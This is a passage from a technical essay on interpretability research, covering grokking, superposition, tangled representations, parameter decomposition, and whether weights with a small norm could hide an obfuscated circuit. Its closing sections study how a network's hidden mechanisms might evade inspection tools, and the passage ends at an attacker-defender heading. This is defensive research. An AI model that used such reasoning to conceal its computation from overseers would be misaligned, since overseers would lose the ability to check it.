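When the training data includes every pair, no new pairs are left to test generalization. Networks trained on only some of the pairs often show grokking, learning to add new pairs long after they have memorized the training pairs. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer had memorized its training data by about epoch 1,400. It then gradually built the rotation method until about epoch 9,400, while its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. That accuracy jumped only afterward, as weight decay removed the memorized solution.

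*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorizes the training data and one that generalizes. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the output scores it produces for a given weight norm. Larger scores lower the loss and smaller weights lower the penalty, so training gradually shifts weight norm to the more efficient circuit. Grokking occurs if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

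A memorizing circuit needs more weights for each new training example, whereas a circuit that adds correctly needs none. There should therefore be a critical number of examples above which adding is more efficient. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on one-layer transformers with p = 113:

- Memorization should become less efficient with more data, while generalization should not. They isolated memorization by training on random labels, and both predictions held on average.
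- A network that has learned to add should forget how if it continues training on few enough examples. Its accuracy on new pairs did collapse, with a sharp transition as they reduced the number of examples.
- The strength of weight decay should not affect the accuracy at which the network ends up after this reversal. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- Near the critical size, some networks might settle on a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly ended this way, one of them with 83% accuracy on new pairs.

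Varma and colleagues count grokking without weight decay as the biggest limitation of their theory. It happens, but it is slower and harder to produce, and Nanda and colleagues never saw it in their networks without some form of regularization. Varma and colleagues suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent also favors the efficient circuit, adding to the effect of weight decay. The margin theorems make this plausible, but the experiments varied only weight decay. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers can also induce or eliminate grokking by controlling the norm of the initial weights.

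In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with other learning rules. Under several of them, including feedback alignment, which sends error signals backward through fixed random weights, the networks fit the training pairs but still failed on new pairs after 15,000 epochs, even with weight decay. Once a network fits its data, weight decay should remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the training outputs. Under the rules that led to grokking, the average norm of this part fell to between 5 and 9. Under the others it stayed between 26 and 135, apparently because their error signals kept replenishing it.

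Circuit efficiency mostly affects which function the network learns, since memorizing and adding give different answers on new pairs. It favors one encoding of addition over another only if one is more efficient. Varma and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between random seeds. They suspect that the starting weights determine which version of a circuit training finds, for example by influencing which frequencies it uses. If so, training does not reliably find the most efficient way of adding, even though it reliably avoids memorization.

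### Clock and pizza

Trained networks also seem to add in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. They called the rotation method the clock algorithm. Adding two angles requires multiplying sines and cosines, which attention can do. When they replaced attention with a constant average, the networks learned a different method, called pizza.

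The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle. If the points lie at angles A and B, their midpoint is cos((A − B)/2) times the point at angle (A + B)/2, so its direction reveals the sum up to a sign. ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, which remove the sign, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which doubles the angle. The score for c is then roughly

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

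The first factor appears only in the pizza algorithm. It is close to zero when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the center. Networks compensate by using several circles. In one pizza network, the largest circle alone gave 33% accuracy, and three circles gave 91%. A clock network reached 100% accuracy with three circles.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention and the width of the network. Stronger attention led to the clock and wider layers led to pizza, and the boundary between them was fairly sharp. But many networks fitted neither description. All of the transformers added perfectly, yet only 34% of those with one layer arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The test for circles was strict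 and could also reject a network with two equally large circles, because the extraction method can mix them. Even so, networks that researchers can read easily may be a minority on this task.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that clock and pizza are different algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group's activations. In Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation in these inputs, and both networks showed the filled disc of midpoints expected from the pizza algorithm. They prove that this disc must appear if each neuron adds a wave in a to a wave in b with the same offset. If the offsets are independent, the result is a torus, the surface of a ring, which they find in networks that receive the two numbers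 separately. The clock cannot occur under these assumptions.

The outputs of the two published networks still differ in Zhong and colleagues' measurements. The pizza network's scores depend strongly on a − b, and the clock network's scores depend on it much less. The dispute is therefore about whether two networks that share a first-layer geometry count as running the same algorithm. Two and a half years after the first paper, researchers still disagreed about what some of the most closely studied small networks compute.

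### A counterexample from parity

Parity shows that minimizing the norm can favor the less readable solution, even on a symmetric task with complete data. The parity of d bits, each +1 or −1, is their product. A ReLU network can compute it by adding the bits and applying a zigzag function that switches between 1 and −1 each time another bit flips. This method is easy to recognize because all the neurons share a single direction. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford prove in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias* (2022) that when the data contain all 2^d inputs, the smallest-norm solutions do not have this form. The norm here is the weight-decay penalty for two-layer ReLU networks, Σ_j |a_j|‖w_j‖.

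For ten bits, the zigzag starts with a slope of size 1 and changes slope nine times, by 2 each time. Its direction (1, …, 1) has length √10, so the penalty is (1 + 18)√10, or about 60.

A solution with a lower penalty averages many narrow peaks. For any pattern of ten signs, three ReLU neurons can form a peak that is 1 on inputs agreeing with the pattern in exactly five places and 0 on all other inputs. Those inputs all have the same parity, so with the appropriate sign, the peak gives the correct output wherever it is nonzero. Each peak has a penalty of 2√10, or about 6.3. Each input lies on the peaks of 252 of the 1,024 patterns, so the average must be scaled up by 1,024/252, which brings the total penalty to about 26.

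Weight decay therefore favors a network of more than 1,500 neurons over one with only ten. The advantage grows with d, because the zigzag's penalty grows roughly as d^1.5, while Ardeshir and colleagues show that the minimum grows as d. They also show that preferring a small norm is not enough to learn parity from as few examples as the best methods need.

In Morwani and colleagues' parity theorem, the margin also determines the features completely, but the computation can still be spread over hundreds of neurons. The relevant bits can be identified from the neurons, but the neurons differ in their patterns of signs, and no single neuron computes the parity. Even for two bits, the identity x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² needs two patterns. The theorem assumes 2^(k−1) neurons for k relevant bits, or 512 for ten bits.

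### One algorithm in different numbers of neurons

On modular addition, too, networks can encode the same algorithm differently. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31. Every learning rule that generalized produced a rotation-based method with the same kind of frequencies. But with Adam and a weight-decay term added to the gradient, the first layer effectively used about 154 neurons, judging by the sizes of their outgoing weights. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that the gradient for each neuron's incoming weights had the same length, the number rose to 254.

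Rescaling the gradients of a network that had already learned to add spread its computation over nearly all its neurons within 300 epochs. The margin and the total norm of the weights changed by at most a few percent, and accuracy on new pairs fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which splitting a neuron into balanced copies did not change the penalty. Someone reading the weights would have more neurons to explain after this spreading. In networks 2,048 neurons wide, removing neurons greedily until accuracy fell to 95% left 33 to 98 neurons after ordinary training and 138 to 229 after training with rescaled gradients.

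An encoding can also keep changing after the loss has almost stopped changing. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained ReLU networks to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 31, using weight decay and an optimizer similar to Muon. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss varied by less than 8% in all 20 runs, and the networks kept answering every training pair correctly. Over the same period, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to at least 92%, and the share of hidden activity that depended on a + b alone rose from about 2% to 12%.

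That is still well below the 40% of the maximum-margin network, which uses a squared activation, so the comparison is rough. So a network can add accurately long before its features resemble those in the theorem. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove that features can change in this way while the loss stays nearly constant, but only for specially constructed starting weights.

### Why modular addition worked

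Symmetry made the proof possible. No pair of numbers is special, so Morwani and colleagues could guess that all examples should have equal weight in the certificate. For a less regular task, the right weights would have to be found, and there might be no simple description of the best neurons. Complete data also mattered, because leaving out some pairs generally breaks the symmetry. A language model is trained on only a tiny fraction of possible texts, with no comparable symmetry among them.

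The choice of network also helped. Squaring a sum produces the products that the rotation method needs, and the L2,3 norm was chosen to suit the squaring activation. Parity is just as symmetric and its data were just as complete, but with ReLU neurons the smallest weights do not implement the simple method.

Researchers also knew what to look for. Each neuron of the maximum-margin network consists of three lists of 113 numbers, few of them close to zero. The lists become simple only after a Fourier transform, which is natural to try on a periodic task. Nanda and colleagues still needed a lot of manual work, and Morwani and colleagues set out to explain features that others had already found. To prove such a theorem for an unfamiliar task, researchers would have to guess the features before anyone had read them from a network.

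Larger models also lack two clearly competing circuits. Varma and colleagues expect them to have many circuits, each contributing something different, such as spelling, grammar or arithmetic. None of these circuits fits the training data alone, so it is unclear how to compare their efficiency.

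## Tangled networks produced by ordinary training

The networks that learned modular addition had a single task and a natural set of features for it, but a language model has to track far more properties of its text than it has neurons, so its features must share neurons. Tangling also appears in small networks that have a single task and enough capacity to solve it cleanly.

### Superposition

A layer stores features in superposition when it holds more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a model that compresses a list x of feature values into a shorter list h = Wx and then approximates x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. When many features were active at once, the trained model gave the most important ones perpendicular directions and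 dropped the rest. When features were rarely active, it kept more of them and let their directions overlap.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden number. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With W = (1, −1), the model stores the features in opposite directions, and the ReLU perfectly recovers either one when it occurs alone. If both occur, they cancel, and the squared error is 2. The average error is therefore 2p². If the model stores only the first feature, its best guess for the second is always p, which gives an average error of p(1 − p). Superposition has the lower error whenever p is below 1/3. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with superposition and 0.0475 without it.

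A penalty on squared weights need not prevent features from sharing dimensions. If every column of W has length one, the sum of squares equals the number of stored features, whatever the angles between them. Opposite pairs fit two features into each dimension and still allow any single active feature to be recovered exactly, so this overlap adds nothing to the norm. Tighter packing increases the norm. For example, five features spaced evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so each has a dot product of 0.31 with its neighbors. Correcting for this overlap requires a negative b and longer columns to compensate, which raises the sum of squares from 5 to about 7.2.

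Weight decay can even favor a hidden number that mixes two features over one that matches a single feature. Suppose exactly one of two features, x₁ and x₂, is always present, as with singular and plural, and a second layer with its own weights has to output both. Using a separate hidden number for each feature requires squared weights that sum to 4. A single hidden number that carries x₁ − x₂ requires only 2, if the constants b are not penalized. Storing x₁ alone and computing x₂ as 1 − x₁ requires about 2.83.

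For someone reading the layer, the price of superposition is interference between overlapping features. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, use a lower bound on it. For r features of length one in d dimensions, the average squared dot product between two of them is at least

(r − d) / (d(r − 1)), if r is larger than d.

Three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, reach this bound of 0.25 exactly. For 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, the bound is only 0.0012, which corresponds to a typical dot product of 0.035. If 20 other features are active with strength 1, their combined interference with any given feature is typically about 0.15. A layer can therefore hold many features with little interference, as long as few of them are active at a time.

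Whole circuits can overlap as well. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy construction in which 64 circuits share layers of only 21 neurons, with one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons, and the sum of a group's weight matrices still has rank 1, so even a rank-1 matrix can combine several circuits.

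Superposition explains why a network with too few neurons becomes tangled, but not why training would fail to reach an orderly solution in a network with enough neurons for one.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared networks that produce the same output but were made in different ways in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images, each drawn by a small network. Users saw 15 images at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated and recombined the parents' networks, and could also add neurons and connections.

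Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and distance from the center and outputs a color, so the image shows the network's entire function. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so an image can show its entire behavior too.

One of the evolved networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation, using extra neurons to pass values unchanged through intermediate layers. They then trained this architecture from new random weights to draw the same image, and its output looked identical to the original. The evolved weights fit the same architecture, so an orderly solution existed.

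In the evolved network, the neuron pictures become left-right symmetric early and stay that way, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The whole network contains only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the two halves do not become symmetric until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that separate mechanisms handle what could be one regularity, such as the shape of both halves of the face, and "entangled" means that mechanisms that should be independent affect each other.

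They also varied single weights and redrew the image. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the image and almost always broke its symmetry. Networks that draw a butterfly and an apple showed the same contrast. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swung the stem and left the rest of the image unchanged.

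The weight test is biased toward the evolved networks, however. Picbreeder users chose among mutated offspring for many generations, so a network whose mutations produced attractive variations was more likely to have descendants. Gradient descent did not select for meaningful changes in single weights. The neuron pictures are better evidence about readability, although they come from three images that people had shaped by hand.

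### Whether a change of basis would reveal order

The trained network might contain the same orderly features as the evolved one, rotated so that each is spread over many neurons. The neuron pictures would then look disordered, but undoing the rotation would recover the features, as in a minimum-norm linear network.

Kumar and colleagues give two replies. They first applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activity varies most, and drew a picture of each direction. These pictures were slightly more orderly than those of the neurons, but far less orderly than those of the evolved network. As they acknowledge, the principal components are only one of many possible bases.

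The other reply, which doesn't depend on finding the right basis, was to pick a random column of a weight matrix and change it along a random direction. This amounts to changing one weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained one still became distorted. If the trained layer differed from an orderly one only by a rotation of its outputs, random directions would on average affect both alike. The test therefore counts strongly against a hidden rotation, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of readable structure, such as non-perpendicular directions or mechanisms that span several layers.

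Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three of their trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make these errors. Such errors suggest that a model uses separate mechanisms for the same operation, but they are direct evidence only about its outputs. A model that adds everything correctly could still use a dozen mechanisms to do it, as the trained skull network illustrates.

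### What the skull tests about weight decay

Kumar and colleagues call their method conventional stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but every step used all 65,536 pixels, so there was no noise from small batches. They trained for 100,000 steps with squared error, a standard random initialization and no weight decay. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use Adam and scale the gradient to length one before each step. They describe this scaling as consistent with the earlier work.

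The skull therefore provides little evidence about most of the preferences in the earlier sections. A regression problem has no margin to maximize, the initial weights were not especially small, Adam lacks much of gradient descent's tendency toward low rank, and training included no penalty on the weights. The missing penalty matters because weight decay discourages useless cancellation, which appeared in the ReLU networks that Kumar and colleagues also trained. Neurons in those networks showed skull shapes overlaid with erratic fine patterns that cancel out before the output.

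Lehman and Stanley did try a penalty on squared weights while studying a different question. They repeatedly trained networks to change one region of an image, such as by opening a mouth, and then to change it back, and they measured the damage to the rest of the image. On four tasks with variations that suited the evolved networks, networks trained from scratch suffered 2.9 to 12 times as much damage as the evolved ones after 30 rounds. They added the penalty to help the networks trained from scratch catch up on one of the butterfly tasks.

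Penalizing large weights did little to reduce the damage. At the best of five strengths, a penalty during the initial training lowered the damage from 0.046 to 0.040, which is within the variation between runs, and made the error of the initial image almost four times as large. A penalty during the later rounds increased the damage, probably because the easiest way to shrink the weights was to degrade the part of the image no longer in the training data.

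This is the most direct evidence that weight decay would not have repaired the trained networks, but it is limited. The experiment covers one image and measures forgetting instead of the order of the hidden neurons. Adam also rescaled the penalty, so it was not the decoupled weight decay of AdamW.

Weight decay may not even favor the evolved skull. The skull network has only 147 nonzero weights, compared with 29,120 weights in the networks that Lehman and Stanley trained from scratch. But a few large weights can have a bigger sum of squares than many small ones, and the layered version needs extra weights for every value it passes along unchanged. The skull therefore shows that training can fail to find an orderly encoding, but not that it failed to find the encoding with the smallest norm.

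### Pruning duplicate neurons

Do and colleagues asked whether redundancy hides order in the trained networks. Their method compares the pictures of all neurons in a layer. When two are similar enough, it deletes one at random, retrains the rest and repeats the process. This reduced a skull network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons showed clearer shapes, many of them symmetric.

The score is the share of nonzero weights that can each be changed slightly with the image still showing a skull, as judged by a vision-language model. Three established pruning methods scored 0 on the skull, the butterfly and the apple, even though they left as many weights as the new method. The weakest version of the new method scored 0.05 on the skull and 0.07 on the butterfly. With better optimizers, it scored at least 0.18 on the skull and at least 0.28 on the butterfly. Muon reached a lower training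 loss than Adam and produced more orderly networks.

At a score of 0.18, more than four out of five weights still failed. The comparison at equal size is more informative because it shows that the number of connections matters less than which ones remain. In another experiment, Do and colleagues kept the evolved network's wiring and retrained its other weights from random values. Adam then found partly symmetric features, but only with the right settings.

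These results are consistent with how weight decay works, since its penalty doesn't fall when balanced copies of a neuron are merged into one. This pruning method, in contrast, removes the copies directly. But the network retrains after every round, which can reorganize what is left, so the method does more than uncover a circuit that was already there.

Do and colleagues also varied the number of layers by up to three in either direction, keeping everything else fixed. For each image, the score peaked at a particular depth and dropped quickly on both sides. More complex images, measured by how poorly they compress, tended to need more layers. This rule is only a rough guide, because they allowed it an error of six layers, twice the range over which they had seen the scores fall.

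They explain the peak by the share of low-loss weight settings that are orderly, which they argue is largest at one width and depth and shrinks rapidly elsewhere. They expect the share to approach 1 at that width and depth, so that training would have to find an orderly solution. But their formula is an upper bound, and for a task with three basic parts they calculate a value of 0.0026 at that point. The theory therefore doesn't support the claim that training must find the orderly solution. Their experiments on a small task of combining stripes support part of the prediction, since orderly solutions were most common at the narrowest suitable width and became rarer in wider networks.

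When Do and colleagues trained one network to draw all three images and pruned it in the same way, the orderly features disappeared. This is a problem for the argument from training bias, because practical networks are wide and perform many tasks.

### A learned penalty on irregular activity

Another approach is to penalize disorder during training. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network, an autoencoder, that compresses the main network's hidden activity to between two and four numbers and then reconstructs it. The main network is trained to minimize its own loss plus a multiple of the reconstruction error, which favors activity regular enough to compress. Shrinking the activity alone can't lower the error, because the method first rescales the activity to a standard spread.

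The autoencoder updates only on the part of the activity that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would gradually adapt to the irregular part, and the pressure on the main network would fade. One version compresses the activity of a single neuron across all inputs, and the other compresses the activity of a whole layer on a single input.

Sheppard and colleagues first used Adam to train networks to draw the butterfly. Without the penalty, the hidden neurons were as irregular as in the earlier study. With it, more of them were symmetric, and some clearly showed the butterfly's shape. The improvement depended on the random seed, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The version that compresses single neurons also produced many redundant ones, so the encoding was not compact even though the activity was more regular.

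They then measured how many steps a two-layer transformer needs to grok division modulo 97, meaning to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems. The table gives the median over eight runs for each setting. For the learned penalty, it shows the fastest version, which acts on single attention connections.

| Training | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| No learned penalty | 98,000 steps | 1,255,000 steps |
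| Learned penalty | 8,000 steps | 11,000 steps |
| Speedup | 12.25 times | 114 times |

Weight decay alone made grokking about 13 times faster, so it does push the network toward a general solution. The learned penalty had a much stronger effect. It also worked without weight decay, but less reliably, as two of the eight runs failed to grok within 4 million steps. In another version without weight decay, seven of eight runs failed.

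Part of the effect may come from the narrow bottleneck rather than from anything the autoencoder learns. When Sheppard and colleagues kept the autoencoder's random weights fixed, the whole-layer versions still made grokking 2.4 to 3 times faster than weight decay alone. The step counts also leave out the autoencoder's extra computation, and the experiment measures how soon a network generalizes, not how easily someone can read it. It does show that a preference for small weights leaves considerable room for a more direct preference for regular activity to speed up generalization.

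### Taking the weights apart

All of this evidence comes from examining a network's neurons or individual weights. If those are the wrong parts to look at, an encoding can seem tangled when it is not. Parameter decomposition is a way to search for better parts in the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a first version, and researchers at the company Goodfire have since developed a method that works on a small language model.

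The method of Bushnaq and colleagues writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece has rank 1. It measures how much of the input lies along v and writes the result along u. Unlike the terms of a singular value decomposition, the pieces can overlap and outnumber the matrix's rows and columns, so they can describe features in superposition.

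Many sums of this form equal W, and most are useless to a reader. The method chooses among them by asking which pieces the network needs on each input:

1. An auxiliary network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece at every position in a text.
2. The method multiplies each piece by a number between g and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, and one with importance 0 can be weakened by any amount.
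3. Training adjusts the pieces and the predictions so that the altered model gives nearly the same output as the original, while as few pieces as possible count as important.

The multipliers are partly random and partly adversarial, chosen by an optimizer that searches for the combination that damages the output most. This test is much stricter than deleting all the unimportant pieces at once. If two pieces have opposite effects that cancel, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the output, so the method has to count both as important. It therefore can't make an encoding look simple by ignoring parts that cancel.

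A further penalty discourages pieces that serve several purposes. The penalty for a piece needed at f positions is roughly f·log₂(1 + f), so one piece needed at 200 positions has a penalty of about 1,530, while two pieces each needed at 100 positions have a combined penalty of about 1,330. Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty after finding pieces that took part in two unrelated computations, one for strongly positive inputs and one for strongly negative inputs. This pattern resembles the opposite pairs in the toy model of superposition.

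### How much of the model the pieces explain

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the word embedding table. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its layers. Of the 38,912 pieces available, about 10,000 remained in use, and on average the model needed 205 of them at each position.

The next table shows how well the pieces predict new text without the remainder Δ. The last column gives the share of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

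| Version | Loss | Share of training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The fourth row is the fairest measure of what a reader gets from the short list of pieces at each position. Its perplexity is about 26% higher than the original model's. This is a large loss in terms of training, because most of a language model's training computation goes into small improvements at the end. The same measure was 10% in earlier work that replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, but the models differ too much for a close comparison.

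The pieces often have recognizable roles, and many of those in attention layers span several heads. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* gives the example of the sentence "the princess lost her crown". The model predicts "her" because one group of pieces carries a signal for "female" forward from "princess", while another detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of words such as "her". This computation would be hard to find by examining heads and neurons one at a time in a network where each does several jobs.

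Editing the weights is a stronger test than describing them. Goodfire found a piece that recognizes the eyes of text emoticons, such as the colon in a sad face. They changed its output to directly favor the letter "o", and the model then completed emoticons as shocked faces. The edit required no training and had about as few side effects as fine-tuning, but it worked somewhat less well.

The search for damaging combinations also shows where the decomposition fails. After 20 steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output, which is zero for identical predictions, was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, so changes to supposedly unimportant pieces had destroyed the model's behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not necessarily be desirable, but the pieces are still not cleanly separate. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model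 Parameters* adds that adversarial testing seemed important for finding which pieces matter to an output. This agrees with the earlier finding that pruning can produce small circuits that leave out part of the computation.

The decomposition weakens the case that ordinary training produces weights too tangled to separate. A network can look disordered neuron by neuron and still consist largely of parts that a better tool can separate. No one has yet applied this tool to the trained skull network, so the two results do not contradict each other. The decomposition of one model also does not show that weight decay, or any other training bias, made its parts separable. Weight-sparse transformers are designed to have connections that are easier to follow, whereas finding the structure here took a second round of optimization after training.

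The method also uses samples of text to learn which pieces matter. If a mechanism responds only to an input that never occurs in the samples, removing it doesn't change any output the method checks. The mechanism can then end up among the unused pieces or in the remainder, which a reader has no reason to inspect.

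## Whether a small-norm network could still be obfuscated

A better tool can sometimes separate what looks tangled when examined one neuron at a time, as parameter decomposition did in a small language model, but an obfuscated encoding would defeat every efficient tool. Training bias would exclude such encodings only if hiding a fact took larger weights than computing the function plainly, and if training avoided those weights because they are larger.

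### Small weights and small circuits

If small weights could hold only a small computation, they might leave no room for a disguise. Jacot (2026), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proves a result of this kind for residual networks, which have a residual stream like that of a transformer. Jacot measures a computation by the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in a circuit that performs it. Circuits handle bits, so they can only approximate a function with real-valued outputs. Let C(f, ε) be the number of gates in the smallest circuit that approximates f with a root-mean-square error of at most ε. The theorem concerns functions for which

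C(f, ε) ≤ cε^(−γ), with γ above 2.

With γ = 4, for example, halving the error can take 16 times as many gates. Jacot calls this regime harder than Monte Carlo, after the method of averaging random samples, which needs about 1/ε² samples for an error of ε. Language models seem to be far inside this regime. Jacot estimates their γ at about 18, based on the rate at which they improve with more data.

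In this regime, suppose f is the average of a million functions that all have the same c and γ. A circuit can approximate f by computing rough versions of many randomly chosen functions and accurate corrections for only a few. A few corrections are enough because they are small. The circuit is larger than a circuit for one of the functions by a constant factor, regardless of how many functions are averaged. This property is a form of convexity, and it suggests that the search for a small circuit could become a smooth optimization problem.

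On the network side, Jacot weights each parameter by its effect on the output. The simpler version of this measure is

R_lin(θ) = Σ_i |θ_i| ‖∂f/∂θ_i‖,

where the second factor is the typical size, over the inputs, of the output's slope in weight i. A pruning argument connects this measure to circuit size. Write r_i for the i-th term of the sum. Suppose we keep a random selection of connections, drawing connection i on average n_i times, and rescale the survivors to compensate for the missing ones. The squared error is then about Σ r_i²/n_i. For a fixed total N of the n_i, it is smallest when n_i is proportional to r_i, and it then equals R_lin²/N. About R_lin²/ε² connections are therefore enough for an error of ε, however large the original network was. With R_lin = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 connections.

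This argument ignores higher-order effects, so the theorem uses a stricter measure, R, based on the largest possible activity and on how strongly later layers can amplify a change. For any ω above 1, it makes two statements, up to constants and slightly different exponents:

- If circuits with ε^(−ω) gates can approximate f, and f is smooth enough, then residual networks can do so with R of order ε^(1−ω).
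- If residual networks can approximate f with R of order ε^(1−ω), then circuits with ε^(−2ω) gates can do so.

Turning a circuit into a network and back can thus square the number of gates. If the smallest circuit has 1,000 gates, minimizing R guarantees only a circuit with at most about a million gates. Jacot suspects that the gap is this wide only when the intermediate steps of the best circuits are highly irregular, and shows that it is much narrower for functions composed of smooth steps. Cryptographic computations may well be among the irregular cases, because they scramble their intermediate bits.

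### What the circuit theorem leaves open

Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, not R. Rescaling a neuron, or adding an idle one with an outgoing weight of zero, can increase that sum without changing even the simpler R_lin.

Rare behavior is a further problem. If a mechanism acts on one input in a million, its typical slope is 1,000 times smaller than if it acted on every input, so it adds little to R_lin. Rarity doesn't reduce R in this way, because R uses worst-case bounds. But the circuit in the theorem only has to be accurate on average. Changing an output by 1 on one input in a million causes a root-mean-square error of 0.001, so a small circuit that approximates the network to within 0.01 can leave out the rare behavior.

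There is also no proof that gradient descent finds weights with the smallest R. Jacot leaves this to future work and expects the main difficulty to be getting past saddle points. In general, no known algorithm finds the smallest circuit much faster than brute force. Jacot expects training to do better when a circuit is a sum or composition of simple circuits that it can learn one at a time. An obfuscated circuit probably doesn't divide up this way, which is a reason to doubt that training would build one.

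### Short programs that nobody can follow

Even a guarantee that a network performs the smallest possible computation wouldn't make it readable. The shortest program for a task shares code and data between its parts wherever that saves space. If one part needs the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 and an unrelated part needs 4, 1, 5, 9, the program can store 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 once and read it from two starting points. The overlap has nothing to do with the task, and anyone who changes a number to adjust one part may break the other. A longer program could keep the lists apart. Weight decay creates a similar overlap when it favors one shared neuron for two unrelated outputs.

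Explaining a short program's consequences can also take far more space than the program itself. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbors are on. The rules can be written in about 200 bits, but explaining why certain patterns tend to occur together may require describing a particular arrangement of 250 cells, and such explanations can be arbitrarily large.

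They can still be found. A glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, can cause a noticeable correlation only if gliders often form by chance, so someone who searches random grids for about as long as the simulation runs will come across them. ARC also notes that finding an explanation people can understand is probably much harder than finding any explanation at all.

### How large an obfuscated circuit must be

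In cryptography, an obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but hides how it does so. Ideally, the rewritten program would reveal nothing beyond what one could learn by running it. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Cryptographers therefore use a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient test can determine which one it was.

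A procedure that always returned the smallest circuit for a function, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, would be a perfect obfuscator by this definition. It would return the same result for any two circuits that compute the same function, so the result couldn't reveal which one it came from. The result might still be easy to read, since the smallest circuit for "x and y" is a single gate. But any helpful structure in the original that took extra gates would be gone.

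Efficient obfuscators work differently, by adding machinery. The definition allows the new circuit to be larger by any polynomial factor, and the early general constructions were far too large for practical use. We can estimate what this overhead does to the weights. With bits represented as 0 and 1, a ReLU network can compute the basic gates as follows:

| Gate | Network version | Sum of squares |
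|---|---|---|
| NOT x | ReLU(1 − x) | 2 |
| x AND y | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 3 |
| x OR y | ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)) | 5 |

A circuit with S gates thus becomes a network with a sum of squares of at most 5S, apart from any weights needed to carry values between distant layers. If obfuscation makes a circuit 1,000 times larger, this limit also rises 1,000-fold. So an obfuscated network doesn't need extremely large weights if the obfuscated circuit has a reasonable size. But this is only an upper limit, and a cleverer arrangement of the weights might avoid most of the increase. To show that obfuscation must increase the norm, we would need a lower limit.

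Jacot's pruning argument suggests a way to get a lower limit for R_lin. Pruning is efficient, because anyone can estimate the terms r_i by running the network on sample inputs. So if no one can efficiently extract a hidden fact from the original network, no one can efficiently extract it from the pruned network either. Otherwise they could prune the original first and then extract the fact. If every network that hides the fact with error ε has at least N connections, then R_lin for the original must be at least about ε√N. For ε = 0.1 and N = 1,000,000, this limit is about 100. But this sketch doesn't work for rare behavior, because pruning may remove the behavior.

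### A game between attacker and defender

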